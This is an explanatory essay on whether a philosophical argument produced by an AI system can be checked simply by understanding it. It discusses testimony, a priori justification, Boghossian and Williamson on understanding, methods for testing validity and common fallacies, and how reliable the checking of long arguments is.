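# Can a philosophical argument from an AI be checked just by understanding it?

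## The claim that a philosophical argument can be checked just by understanding it

Language models, AI systems that are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt, now write a good deal of philosophy. How far readers can rely on it depends on how they can check it, and many people think checking philosophy differs from checking work in most other subjects.

Suppose a language model writes that a drug halved the rate of strokes in a trial of four thousand patients. Readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether the trial took place. They have to find the published results or trust someone who has. Now suppose the same model produces an argument that nobody has free will. The premises, steps and conclusion are all on the page, so a reader who understands them seems to have everything needed to judge the argument. If so, it matters little that a machine wrote it or that the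 machine sometimes gets facts wrong.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper on how people treat AI systems' reports about their own inner states, makes a similar division. When an AI system states that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, or that some legal precedent applies to a case, people treat the statement as testimony, verifying it where they can and adjusting their trust where they cannot. The paper puts analytical output under a separate heading but still classes it as testimony. Anyone who thinks that a philosophical argument contains its own evidence would reject that classification.

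Journal editors already face this question. In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI to start a debate (Linacre, *Philosophically speaking*, 2026). Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that some referee reports have been written by AI. One estimate is that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance (Daily Nous, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?*, 2026). Editors would save a lot of work if they could check such papers just by reading them carefully.

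### Arguments, and what can be wrong with them

An argument, in the philosopher's sense, consists of a conclusion and one or more premises, which are the statements that its author puts forward as reasons for the conclusion. Here is a short one about free will:

1. If events before our births settle every choice we make, then we never choose freely.
2. Events before our births settle every choice we make.
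3. Therefore, we never choose freely.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. A valid argument can still have false premises. If lines 2 and 3 are swapped, the argument goes from our lack of freedom to the power of past events. It is then no longer valid, because we might lack freedom for some other reason. Both versions contain the same sentences, so a hurried reader could confuse them.

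A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true. Philosophers also use arguments that aim only to make a conclusion likely, and for these the reader has to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

Many philosophers reject the first premise in the example because they think a choice can be free even if earlier events settled it, and they argue about this by asking what freedom is. The second premise is a claim about how the physical world works, so a text can contain the whole argument about free will without containing the evidence for that premise.

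Philosophers call a claim a priori when a person can know it, or justifiably believe it, without relying on observation as evidence. The standard example is that every bachelor is unmarried. A reader has to see the sentence to take it in, but seeing it is not a reason to believe it. Believing something on testimony means believing it because someone said it, rather than seeing the reasons for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the familiar example of asking a stranger for directions, where even a hearer who knows nothing about the route can usually tell whether the speaker is a local. Philosophers disagree over whether testimony has any proper place in philosophy, a question Allen takes up in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?*

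The alternative to testimony that matters most here is conceptual inspection, which means assessing an argument by thinking about its content alone. A reader does this when they test the free-will argument by trying to imagine a free choice that past events had settled, but not when they consult a physics textbook.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that philosophical arguments carry their own evidence may have any of three claims in mind.

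The sufficiency claim is that understanding a philosophical argument is enough to verify it. Verifying an argument means reaching a well-founded verdict that it is sound. In the strongest form of the claim, understanding an argument takes much more than knowing what the words mean. Someone who understands the free-will argument, for example, sees how the premises bear on the conclusion and what would have to be the case for each premise to be true. If a reader accepts a bad argument, a defender of the claim can reply that the reader had not understood something in it. But if every mistake counts as a failure of understanding, readers cannot use their understanding as a check until they know that they have it, and a reader who has missed something often feels no different from one who has not.

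Disagreement among philosophers is a further difficulty. They have argued about free will for centuries, though the leading figures on each side can state the other side's arguments very well. Tőzsér (2023), in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, treats such permanent disagreement as a sign that philosophers cannot establish truths at all. Even if that conclusion is too strong, people who understood the same arguments should reach the same verdicts much more often than they do if understanding an argument were enough to verify it. A defender might answer that some of them are too committed to a theory to see whether an argument works. That may well be true, but an outsider would still not know which ones.

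The weaker, no-outside-information claim is that a competent reader can verify a philosophical argument by reflection, with nothing beyond the text. This allows for hard work after the reader has understood the argument, such as a week of looking for counterexamples or three pages of rewriting to find out what a key term means. Anyone who accepts the sufficiency claim should accept this one too, but someone can accept this one and reject the sufficiency claim. A mathematician who follows every line of a long proof and then checks it is treating understanding and checking as separate steps.

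The source-irrelevance claim is that once a reader understands an argument, facts about who or what produced it don't help the reader assess it. This does not follow from the no-outside-information claim. For example, an accountant can check a column of figures without help, but still has a reason to add it up again after learning that the clerk who prepared it was drunk.

One can also think that authorship should not count and still deny that understanding is enough. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt come close to this position in *Publishing Robots*. They argue that if an AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, and that journals should judge papers primarily by their excellence, not their authorship. In their main example, Bob wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He submits it with a cover letter explaining the miracle,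 and the referees and editors accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should publish it. They would say the same if Bob had pressed keys at random for half an hour, or had thrown his laptop down the stairs and found the paper on it at the bottom.

None of this commits them to the claim that understanding an argument is enough to check it. They propose that a journal should consider an AI-generated paper only if at least one human sponsors it, and the sponsor's duties include checking the citations. They point out that referees and editors cannot be expected to know all the sources and facts that an AI might get wrong or make up. A referee could fully understand Bob's paper without knowing whether the philosophers it quotes wrote those words.

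The proposal is somewhat strained, since papers by humans need no sponsor. Authorship is supposed to have little bearing on the verdict, but it affects how much checking comes first. Eva and colleagues are also asking what journals should publish, which is not quite the same as what a reader should believe. Still, the combination is coherent, and it is probably what many people mean when they say they do not care who wrote an argument as long as it is good.

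A dispute in the ethics of sport involved both kinds of check. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes a paper in which an author named Demas argued against games that allow performance-enhancing drugs, and a critique by Arandjelović that appeared in March 2026. Arandjelović objected to weak reasoning, exaggerated claims and inconsistent views about risk and autonomy, and also complained about the paper's references. A reader can test the charge of inconsistency just by comparing two of Demas's passages, but has to look up the references to test the complaint about them.

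### From Plato's *Meno* to the present

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an old example of the experience that makes these claims tempting. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, which has an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy answers four feet, but that square has an area of sixteen. He then tries three feet and gets nine. Socrates puts four copies of the original square together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts one of the original squares in half, so the tilted square is made of four halves of two square feet each. Its area is therefore eight square feet, twice that of the original square.

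The boy can see this without taking it on trust, and it would be just as evident if a fool had drawn the lines.

In Plato's account, though, the boy is also confident about his first answer, which is wrong. After the boy reaches the right one, Socrates compares his new opinions to a dream and says that he will know the matter as well as anyone only if someone questions him about it many times and in many ways. So Socrates doesn't think that seeing the result once amounts to knowing it. The story fits the no-outside-information claim fairly well, because the boy needs only the figure, the questions and his own thinking, but it gives less support to the sufficiency claim.

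The comparison with geometry holds only if philosophy is enough like it, which is a separate question. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, George Bealer carefully defends the view that philosophy is at least independent of the sciences. He holds that most of the central philosophical questions that can be answered at all by standard theoretical means can in principle be answered without relying substantively on science. This claim allows for exceptions and concerns what philosophical investigation could achieve, perhaps over a very long time. Someone could accept it and still doubt that one reader can verify one paper from the text alone.

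Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, gives a reason for that doubt. He observes that answering a question in metaphysics may require considering issues in semantics (the study of meaning) and epistemology (the study of knowledge), or going outside philosophy to physics. Semantics and epistemology threaten the no-outside-information claim less than they appear to, because a reader who is missing a point about meaning might work it out with enough ability and patience. Physics is a bigger problem for the claim, because a reader can't work out a result in physics just by thinking longer.

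In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, the pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog calls philosophy "a mostly a priori domain". The essay's example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a very reliable predictor has already filled them based on a forecast of your choice. Nobody needs a physical experiment to work on it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people can generally recognize better philosophy than they can produce, so it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level.

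But the same essay begins from the difficulty that answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable", before proposing ways to get good philosophy out of AI systems. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the essayist seems to mean that there is no independent result to compare an answer with, as there is for an election forecast. A subject can do without laboratories and, for that reason, offer no test that would show a confident reader to be wrong. A reader can also recognize that Parfit argues well without knowing whether he is right. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, yet at least one of them would have to be mistaken about morality.

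Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, grants that "a sound argument is a sound argument", whatever its source. He was conceding a point to people who think insisting on human prose is a kind of fetishism, but he went on to argue that authorship still gives a busy reader useful evidence about quality. His remarks, from July 2026, appear in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*.

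Taken literally, the phrase is about what makes an argument sound, and nobody thinks an author's identity can make a false premise true. The source-irrelevance claim is about readers, who can see the argument's words but must rely on their own judgment that it is sound. Who wrote the argument could affect how sure they should be of that judgment, even if it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

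Other writers have put the point more mildly, allowing that the source matters somewhat. Daniel Kodsi, who edits *The Philosophers' Magazine*, thinks it matters less who first generated a sentence than whether the sentence is true or illuminating. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) discusses his defense of AI-supported writing. A contributor to an online forum wrote, in a post titled *How to use AI effectively to do philosophy*, that whether an argument comes from a person or an AI "is secondary".

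### The jobs that checking involves

Much of the disagreement comes from the assumption that checking an argument is a single task. It involves at least six tasks, and a reader can do one well and another badly.

1. Grasping the argument. The reader has to work out what each sentence means and how the parts fit together. This can fail in an unfamiliar way with AI text. A commenter at Daily Nous who had asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to continue a half-written paper found some of its reasoning hard to follow, and had no confidence that there was any sense in it to find.
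2. Testing the steps. In the free-will argument, this means asking whether line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2.
3. Judging the premises. Could a choice be free if earlier events had settled it? Line 1 stands or falls with the answer.
4. Verifying the facts. Line 2 needs support from physics, and a longer version of the argument would probably cite experiments and quote other philosophers.
5. Looking for missing objections. An author can answer every objection in the text and leave out the one that matters. Someone might object here that past events settle our choices only by way of our own deliberation, and that this is all the freedom anyone wanted.
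6. Deciding how far to trust one's own verdict. A reader who has done everything else has arrived at a judgment, and equally careful readers have arrived at the opposite one.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing, which keeps some of these jobs separate. For each argument, it records the premises separately from a claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections, so a critic can accept all the premises and dispute only whether they support the conclusion. The system links interpretations of other authors to their sources and to rival interpretations. For arguments in formal notation, it uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It also has some tools for assessing probabilities, but how far a particular reader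 should trust a verdict depends on the reader as well as the argument.

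## How understanding could count as evidence

Anyone who knows what a quadrilateral is can work out that it has four interior angles. The usual definition doesn't mention angles, only four line segments joined end to end to make a closed figure. Getting from the segments to the angles takes a moment's thought, but no measuring or looking anything up. Someone asked for evidence could point to little except their understanding of what quadrilaterals are.

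Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, calls a proposition epistemically analytic if a person can justifiably believe it just by understanding it. This idea is about how people know things, whereas an older doctrine held that some sentences are true because of their meaning alone. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), Boghossian considers the older doctrine discredited, since even "all squares are four-sided" is about squares and not about the word "square".

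The sufficiency claim would hold for any argument whose premises and steps were all like the one about quadrilaterals. There is also a more general reason to think that understanding must provide some evidence. Suppose a reader checks a quotation against the book and sees that the wording differs. The reader still has to infer that the quotation is wrong, and confirming that inference in a second book would require another inference. Anyone who trusts any check therefore relies on some steps that are supported only by their understanding of them. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about why such reliance is legitimate and how far it can extend.

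### Rational insight

One old answer is that people can see, just by thinking, that certain things must be true. Laurence BonJour defended this view in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). Suppose Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl. A reader who knows what "taller" means can see that Ann must be taller than Carl. BonJour holds that this insight justifies the belief without any rule or further reasoning.

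BonJour allows that people can be wrong about what must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, he rests the justification on apparent insight, in which a proposition appears to the thinker to be necessarily true. In *Epistemological objections to rationalism*, a chapter of his 1998 book, he finds it hard to doubt that an apparent insight gives some sort of reason for belief. The harder question is whether it gives a compelling reason to think that the belief is true.

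Boghossian criticized this account in his half of *Blind Reasoning* (2003), an exchange with the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson. When people see a tree, the tree affects their eyes, but a logical relation is abstract and can't affect anything. BonJour suggested that when someone thinks about triangles, the property of being triangular is itself present in the thought, where the thinker can examine it. Boghossian replied that this property would be just as present in the thought that a triangle's angles add up to 320 degrees as in the thought that they add up to 180, so its presence can't explain why only the second belief is justified.

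Boghossian's other objection has more to do with checking arguments, and it resembles one that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The free-will argument in the previous section has the form called modus ponens: from "if P, then Q" and "P", infer "Q". Suppose a reader has the insight that every argument of this form is valid. To apply it, the reader has to reason that if the free-will argument has this form, it is valid; that it does have this form; and that it is therefore valid. This reasoning is itself modus ponens, so the insight is useful only to someone who can already reason this way.

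A separate insight into each argument would not help either. The reader would still need one more inference, from "this argument is valid and I have good reason to accept its premises" to "I have good reason to accept its conclusion". The philosopher Crispin Wright described a way to avoid this step, without endorsing it. Perhaps appreciating that a conclusion follows justifies accepting it directly, much as looking at the sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian thinks the gap between what the reader sees and what the reader concludes is too wide for that. If he is right, readers must be able to make some inferences justifiably without first establishing that those inferences are good.

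### Intuition as a seeming

George Bealer, who defends philosophy's independence from the sciences, describes intuition more modestly, as a state in which something seems to a person to be necessary or possible. A seeming is different from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to people who have measured both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. To some people the two remaining doors still seem equally likely to hide the prize, even though they know that the door the contestant did not pick has a two in three chance.

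Bealer argues that intuitions count as evidence because they come from a grasp of concepts. Someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh has misunderstood the concept and will misapply it. Someone who can't tell whether an oral agreement could be a contract has understood that concept incompletely. Bealer holds that a person with neither defect, thinking in ideal conditions, would necessarily apply the concept correctly most of the time. Someone who happened to guess well would have no such guarantee, because the guesses could just as easily have been wrong.

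Bealer acknowledges that nobody thinks in ideal conditions. He claims only that we approximate them for "suitably elementary propositions", though he believes there are many of these.

Elijah Chudnoff extends the idea to conclusions that take some work to see. For example, a person might imagine sliding one circle over another of a different size until it becomes clear that they can't cross at more than two points. Another of his examples is that if *a* is less than 1, then 2 − 2*a* is greater than 0. When *a* equals 1, the result is 0. If *a* is smaller but not negative, 2*a* is less than 2, so something is left over, and if *a* is negative, subtracting 2*a* adds to the 2. After these steps, the general claim just seems true. Chudnoff holds that this seeming justifies the belief, whatever reasoning led to it, because it presents the truth to the mind somewhat as perception presents a physical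 object. This is probably the best account for a defender of the sufficiency claim, since it allows that a reader may need a week to see that an argument works.

In the circles example, the thinker ends up with some idea of why the claim is true, but people make many philosophical judgments before they can explain them. Suppose a man looks at a clock that shows one o'clock, and it is one o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. He has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say he doesn't know the time. Such examples, called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, persuaded most philosophers that knowledge is more than justified true belief, but philosophers have never agreed on what else it takes. Boghossian points out that the verdict simply strikes people as true, and they look for the reason afterward.

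Boghossian thinks a verdict about a Gettier case can be justified because it seems true to people who understand what knowledge is. Williamson says that when he considers such a case, he finds only an inclination to believe the verdict, not a separate seeming. Boghossian answers that being inclined to believe something is not usually a reason to believe it, and that the verdict can't have come from people's theory of knowledge, since it refuted the theory they held. This is a fair point about Gettier cases, but it also means that a reader can accept a premise because it seems true and have no grounds for it that anyone else could examine. We need experiments to find out how stable such verdicts are.

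### Concepts that come with inferences

A third account, from Christopher Peacocke, doesn't depend on any inner seeing. He proposed that to have the concept *and*, a thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling", such as the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple". The thinker must find them compelling without having derived them from anything else, and without needing to treat their correctness as depending on anything else. If someone accepted the premise about Mary but saw no reason to accept the conclusion, we would naturally wonder whether they meant "and" at all.

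Boghossian had argued in "Analyticity" (1997) that facts about understanding could explain knowledge of logic. In "Blind Reasoning" he applied the idea to modus ponens. If nobody can have thoughts involving "if" without being willing to reason by modus ponens, then nobody could have gathered evidence for modus ponens before starting to use it. People can hardly be at fault for lacking evidence they had no way to get, so he considers this "blind" reasoning blameless.

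But some concepts seem to come with bad inferences. "Boche" is an old term of abuse for Germans, and on one account of its meaning, anyone who has the concept is willing to infer that a person is boche because they are German, and that they are cruel because they are boche. The word's existence doesn't entitle anyone to conclude that all Germans are cruel. Boghossian invents another word, "flurg", whose rules let a person call any equation of a certain type flurg, and then infer that any flurg equation corresponds to a particular kind of mathematical object. Together the rules amount to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a deep result in number theory. They never lead from truth to falsehood, but nobody can come to know that result just by adopting the word.

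These examples should worry anyone who reads philosophy full of new technical terms, because a definition can contain a substantial claim that isn't listed among the premises. Boghossian's remedy is that a good concept leaves open whether anything fits it. A physicist can understand "neutrino" by accepting that if certain particles exist, they are neutrinos, and then ask whether they exist. When a concept has such a cautious version, people ought to use it. "If" has no cautious version, because stating one would require "if". The entitlement therefore belongs to a small group of basic logical concepts, although Boghossian doesn't say exactly which ones.

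Boghossian also sets aside whether an inference has to be valid to justify its conclusion, and defends only the claim that the inference is blameless. A reader who wants to know whether an argument is sound needs more than that. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, make the more basic objection that facts about meaning or having concepts can't be the fundamental reason we are justified in using modus ponens. In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian wrote that a correct understanding of inference threatened his earlier account. By 2020 he had decided, in what he called a substantial change of mind, that a theory of a priori knowledge needs intuitions.

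### Vixens and Vann McGee

Williamson objects that people can understand a sentence and still refuse to accept it, however obvious it looks. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he tests this on "every vixen is a vixen". He imagines a man, Peter, who thinks that a sentence of the form "every F is a G" is true only if there are some Fs. Peter has also come to believe, for bizarre reasons, that there are no foxes, so he concludes that the sentence is false. Another man, Stephen, has a theory about vague words on which some remote ancestors of today's foxes are borderline cases, and it is neither true nor false that they are vixens. By the logic he has adopted, "if it is a vixen, then it is a vixen" isn't true of such an animal, so he doesn't accept that every vixen is a vixen.

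Peter and Stephen may both be badly wrong, but they speak ordinary English and can discuss vixens with anyone. Their mistakes, if they are mistakes, concern logic and the existence of foxes rather than the meanings of words.

Vann McGee is a real example, and a distinguished logician. In 1985 he published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens based on the 1980 US presidential election. Polls had shown Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. McGee's argument goes like this:

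1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Someone following the polls had good reason to believe the premises but not the conclusion, because if Reagan had lost, the winner would almost certainly have been Carter. McGee concluded that modus ponens is not strictly valid, since it can fail when the conclusion is an "if" sentence. Many logicians disagree, but it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand "if".

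Williamson thinks he could construct a case like these for any sentence or inference. If he is right, someone can understand any sentence or inference without accepting it, and accounts like Peacocke's lose their basis. Williamson's half of *Blind Reasoning* challenges Boghossian's version of the account.

Boghossian answers that a person can keep a disposition without acting on it. Williamson's own comparison is a prisoner in handcuffs, who may still be disposed to hit out. Someone whose theory leads them to reject an inference may find it as compelling as ever when they consider it by itself. Williamson had foreseen this reply and imagined an expert who, after years of resisting an inference, gradually stops finding it compelling. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), Boghossian calls this expert Vanna. Suppose Vanna can no longer see why anyone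 would infer that Mary ate the apple from the fact that Mary ate the apple and the pear. Boghossian doubts that Vanna still has our concept of *and*, and suspects that the example is persuasive only because she is an expert. If expertise made no difference, someone should be able to describe a child who had mastered "and" but had never seen any appeal in the inference, and he doesn't believe anyone can.

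Paolo Casalegno came close to describing such a person. His Mary has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences, but when she looks at a scene she can correctly say "The box is red and the book is blue". Boghossian replies that he means the full mastery of an expert, which Mary lacks, and that it is hard to see how the example would work for "if". His reply seems right, but it raises the standard considerably. Ordinary readers can't assume they have an expert's mastery of every concept in a philosophy paper.

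Boghossian gives a different answer for beliefs that rest on understanding without being part of it, such as the one about quadrilaterals. Suppose someone in New York clearly sees a fox, but believes that the city has no foxes, only a local breed of dog that looks like them. This person has good evidence of a fox but ignores it. Boghossian thinks an expert's theories can similarly keep the expert from recognizing the justification that understanding provides. Other defenders could propose a looser connection between understanding and knowledge. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes Williamson's target as a strict link, on which a person understands if and only if they assent, and treats this as only one way to connect the two. Perhaps understanding normally puts people in a position to know certain truths, even if some people never come to know them.

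Boghossian has the stronger case about "and", and McGee's doubts don't affect the free-will argument, whose conclusion isn't an "if" sentence. But these answers give the sufficiency claim little support. They allow that people may have a justification they cannot use, whereas verifying an argument means reaching a well-founded verdict. Readers also can't easily tell whether their theories are obscuring a good reason or correcting a bad one. Williamson feels inclined to believe that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. He resists because the principle leads to a contradiction: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. He is right to trust the theory over his inclination, but Peter would say the same about his own theory and vixens.

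### Two senses of "understand"

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that in the same way the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. On the usual reading, the argument fails because "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable", in the sense Mill needs, means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that aren't worth desiring. A reader has to understand the argument quite well to notice this, so it would be strange to say that someone who can explain the mistake hasn't understood Mill.

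A person can understand why something is the case only if it is the case. Nobody understands why the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, because it isn't. People may wrongly believe they understand it, and may even have an explanation based on the wall's great length. If a reader understands why nobody has free will, then nobody has free will.

It is easy to believe that understanding an argument is enough to check it if we confuse two senses of "understanding". In the first sense, readers understand why the conclusion is true. This guarantees that the conclusion is true, but readers can't know they have this understanding until they know the conclusion is true, so they can't use it to check the argument. In the second sense, readers grasp what the argument says and how it is supposed to work. They can do this before they reach a verdict, but they can also do it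 with a worthless argument.

A defender can reasonably reply that understanding an argument is supposed to let readers tell whether it works, not to favor a positive verdict. Readers who understand Mill's argument can see that it fails, and readers who understand the argument about Ann, Ben and Carl can see that it works. This is the most defensible version of the claim, and it is correct about both examples.

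Understanding an argument isn't always enough to check it, even when the argument is very short. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand it, but mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it. In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian considers someone who is told that *n* is greater than 2 and immediately infers that the two sides of the equation are unequal. The inference can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, and the person understands all of it, but without a proof they have no justification for making it.

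### Which arguments the theories cover

The theories work best for short steps in terms that the reader has mastered, such as inferring "A" from "A and B", applying modus ponens to simple sentences, or drawing an obvious consequence from a definition. For these steps, the sufficiency claim is more or less true. Longer chains of reasoning and some vague words bring further problems. For example, a cone-shaped pile of a thousand beans is a heap, and taking one bean from a heap leaves a heap. Both premises seem true to people who know what a heap is, but applying the second one 999 times leads to the conclusion that a single bean is a heap. Anyone can see that something has gone wrong, but philosophers still disagree about what.

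Moral principles are a much larger exception. Suppose someone's concept of wrongness includes the idea that it is wrong to ignore another person's pain when relieving it would require little sacrifice. Boghossian points out that we can always ask whether this concept is correct, that is, whether it picks out the acts that deserve moral disapproval, whereas nobody can sensibly ask whether a concept of quadrilaterals gives them the correct number of sides. He concludes that understanding alone cannot justify any substantive moral principle, not even that it is wrong to inflict severe pain on babies for fun, though he thinks few propositions are better justified. On his view, the justification must come from intuitions that go beyond a grasp of the concepts.

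The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the reply that a deep understanding of "wrong" includes knowing that certain acts are wrong. But professional moral philosophers presumably understand the word about equally deeply, and their intuitions sometimes differ. Boghossian's explanation is that their theories affect what seems true to them. The reply also makes knowing the moral truth part of understanding the word, so a reader could no longer use that understanding to find out whether a moral premise is true.

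Boghossian believes his argument also applies to claims about rationality and justified belief. If he is right, understanding alone can't verify the central principles of ethics or much of the theory of knowledge. It probably can't verify verdicts about Gettier cases either, since he suspects that knowledge is also a normative concept.

Just by understanding the free-will argument, a competent reader can see that its conclusion follows from its premises. But understanding alone does not establish the first premise, that we never choose freely if events before our births settle our choices. An author could make the premise self-evident by defining a free choice as one that earlier events did not settle, but an opponent would then ask whether that is the kind of freedom people care about.

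## Checking whether the conclusion follows, by eye and by machine

The free-will argument has two premises and one step, so a reader can quickly see that it is valid. A philosophy paper can contain dozens of steps, some of them unstated, and the reader has to judge each one. Judging whether the steps follow depends less on anything outside the text than any other part of checking an argument does. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026) lists some philosophical problems that can be solved, in reply to people who think philosophy's problems can't be, and one of them is "Is argument A valid?"

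### Testing a step

A reader can test whether an argument is valid by trying to describe a situation in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. It often helps to keep the pattern of the argument and change the subject. The free-will argument becomes invalid when its second premise and its conclusion trade places, and an argument about Paris with the same pattern shows why:

1. If Paris is in Spain, then Paris is in Europe.
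2. Paris is in Europe.
3. Therefore, Paris is in Spain.

One counterexample like this shows that the pattern is unreliable, but failing to find one shows much less, because the reader may have missed one. To show that an argument is valid, a reader has to get from the premises to the conclusion by steps that are each plainly valid, such as modus ponens.

Authors also leave premises out. Someone might argue that fish feel no pain because they have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. This is invalid as stated, but most readers will add the premise that only animals with a neocortex feel pain. That makes the argument valid, but people disagree about the added premise. A reader can make any argument valid this way, if necessary by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". This only moves the doubt from the inference to the added premise, and a generous reader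 may add it without noticing.

### A fallacy worked through

This argument for fatalism, in one version or another, has troubled people since antiquity:

1. If it is true today that Ann will go to Leeds tomorrow, then she must go to Leeds tomorrow.
2. It is true today that Ann will go to Leeds tomorrow.
3. Therefore, she must go to Leeds tomorrow.

It looks like modus ponens, and the first premise sounds harmless. The trouble is the word "must". Logicians write □ for "necessarily". If T stands for "it is true today that Ann will go" and G for "Ann goes", the first premise could mean either of two things:

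- □(T → G): necessarily, if T is true, then Ann goes.
- T → □G: if T is true, then Ann's going is necessary.

The first reading is obviously true, because if Ann stayed at home, it would not have been true today that she would go. But the conclusion, □G, doesn't follow from it. Suppose Ann will go but could stay at home. If she stayed, T would have been false all along. Both premises are true in this situation, yet her going isn't necessary.

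On the second reading the argument is valid. But the premise now means that a prediction's being true is enough to rule out every alternative, and nobody who doubted fatalism would accept that.

A reader who goes through the argument line by line can easily miss this. They take "must" in the harmless sense when they ask whether line 1 is true, and in the strong sense when they ask whether line 3 follows. Both answers are right, but they apply to different arguments. A reader can fix this by choosing one meaning, rewriting every line to fit it, and then asking both questions again. The same method works for Mill's "desirable".

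Another common mistake, which logicians call a quantifier shift, is to change the order of "every" and "some". Suppose two guards share a gate, and each is off duty at some time during the day. It clearly doesn't follow that there is a time when both are off duty. Many critics find the same mistake in Thomas Aquinas's third argument for the existence of God, which seems to go from the claim that each perishable thing fails to exist at some time to the claim that, if everything were perishable, there would have been a time when nothing existed. The mistake is hard to spot because English often uses nearly the same sentence for both claims.

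An argument can also assume what it is supposed to prove. Someone might argue that memory is reliable because they remember it usually being right. Checking whether each step follows won't expose this fault, since "P, therefore P" is valid. In some sense the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion, so the test is whether someone who doubted the conclusion could still have a reason to accept the premises. The answer depends on the reader, so this is not a question of logic.

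### Long chains of reasoning

René Descartes worried about arguments too long to take in at once. In Rule 3 of his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, he distinguished intuition, in which an attentive mind sees something too clearly to doubt it, from deduction, in which the mind moves through a series of such insights. Someone following a long deduction is like someone inspecting a chain who can't see all the links together but remembers that each one was attached to the next. The certainty of the conclusion therefore depends partly on memory.

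In Rule 7, Descartes proposed an exercise for someone who has worked out how A is related to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but doesn't yet see how A is related to E. They run through the series repeatedly until they can pass from the first relation to the last so quickly that they hardly rely on memory. Rule 11 adds that this practice makes the mind quicker and increases how much it can take in. The advice is good for a series this short, but it is hard to see how anyone could follow it for five hundred relations.

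David Hume drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 1, Part 4, Section 1). The rules of a demonstrative science such as arithmetic are infallible, he wrote, but people make mistakes in applying them, so in practice all knowledge turns into probability. No mathematician fully trusts a new proof. Confidence grows each time the mathematician goes over it, grows more when friends approve, and is greatest when scholars generally accept it. Hume also argued that even the short steps are not completely certain. A long sum consists of short additions, so if each addition were completely certain, the total would be too, yet nobody claims to be certain of a very long sum.

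Suppose a reader judges each step of an argument correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of judging *n* steps correctly is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 67% for 40 steps and 37% for 100. To have a 95% chance of judging all 100 steps correctly, the reader could make only about one mistake in every two thousand steps.

Real mistakes aren't independent. A tired reader makes several in an afternoon, and a reader who is confused about a term may go wrong wherever it appears. This clustering makes a perfect first reading more likely. If no two mistakes ever fell in the same reading, only 60% of readings of a 40-step argument would be perfect. If all the mistakes came together, on one reading in every hundred, 99% of readings would be perfect however long the argument was.

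Rereading, by contrast, helps only if the second reading doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. If the mistakes in the two readings are unrelated and the reader sorts out every step on which the readings disagree, a mistake survives only if it happens twice, which has a chance of one in ten thousand at each step. But if half of the reader's mistakes come from a settled misunderstanding and recur every time, rereading can remove at most the other half.

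| | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, independent mistakes | 67% | 37% |
| Many readings, half of the mistakes always recur | 82% | 61% |
| Two readings with unrelated mistakes | 99.6% | 99.0% |

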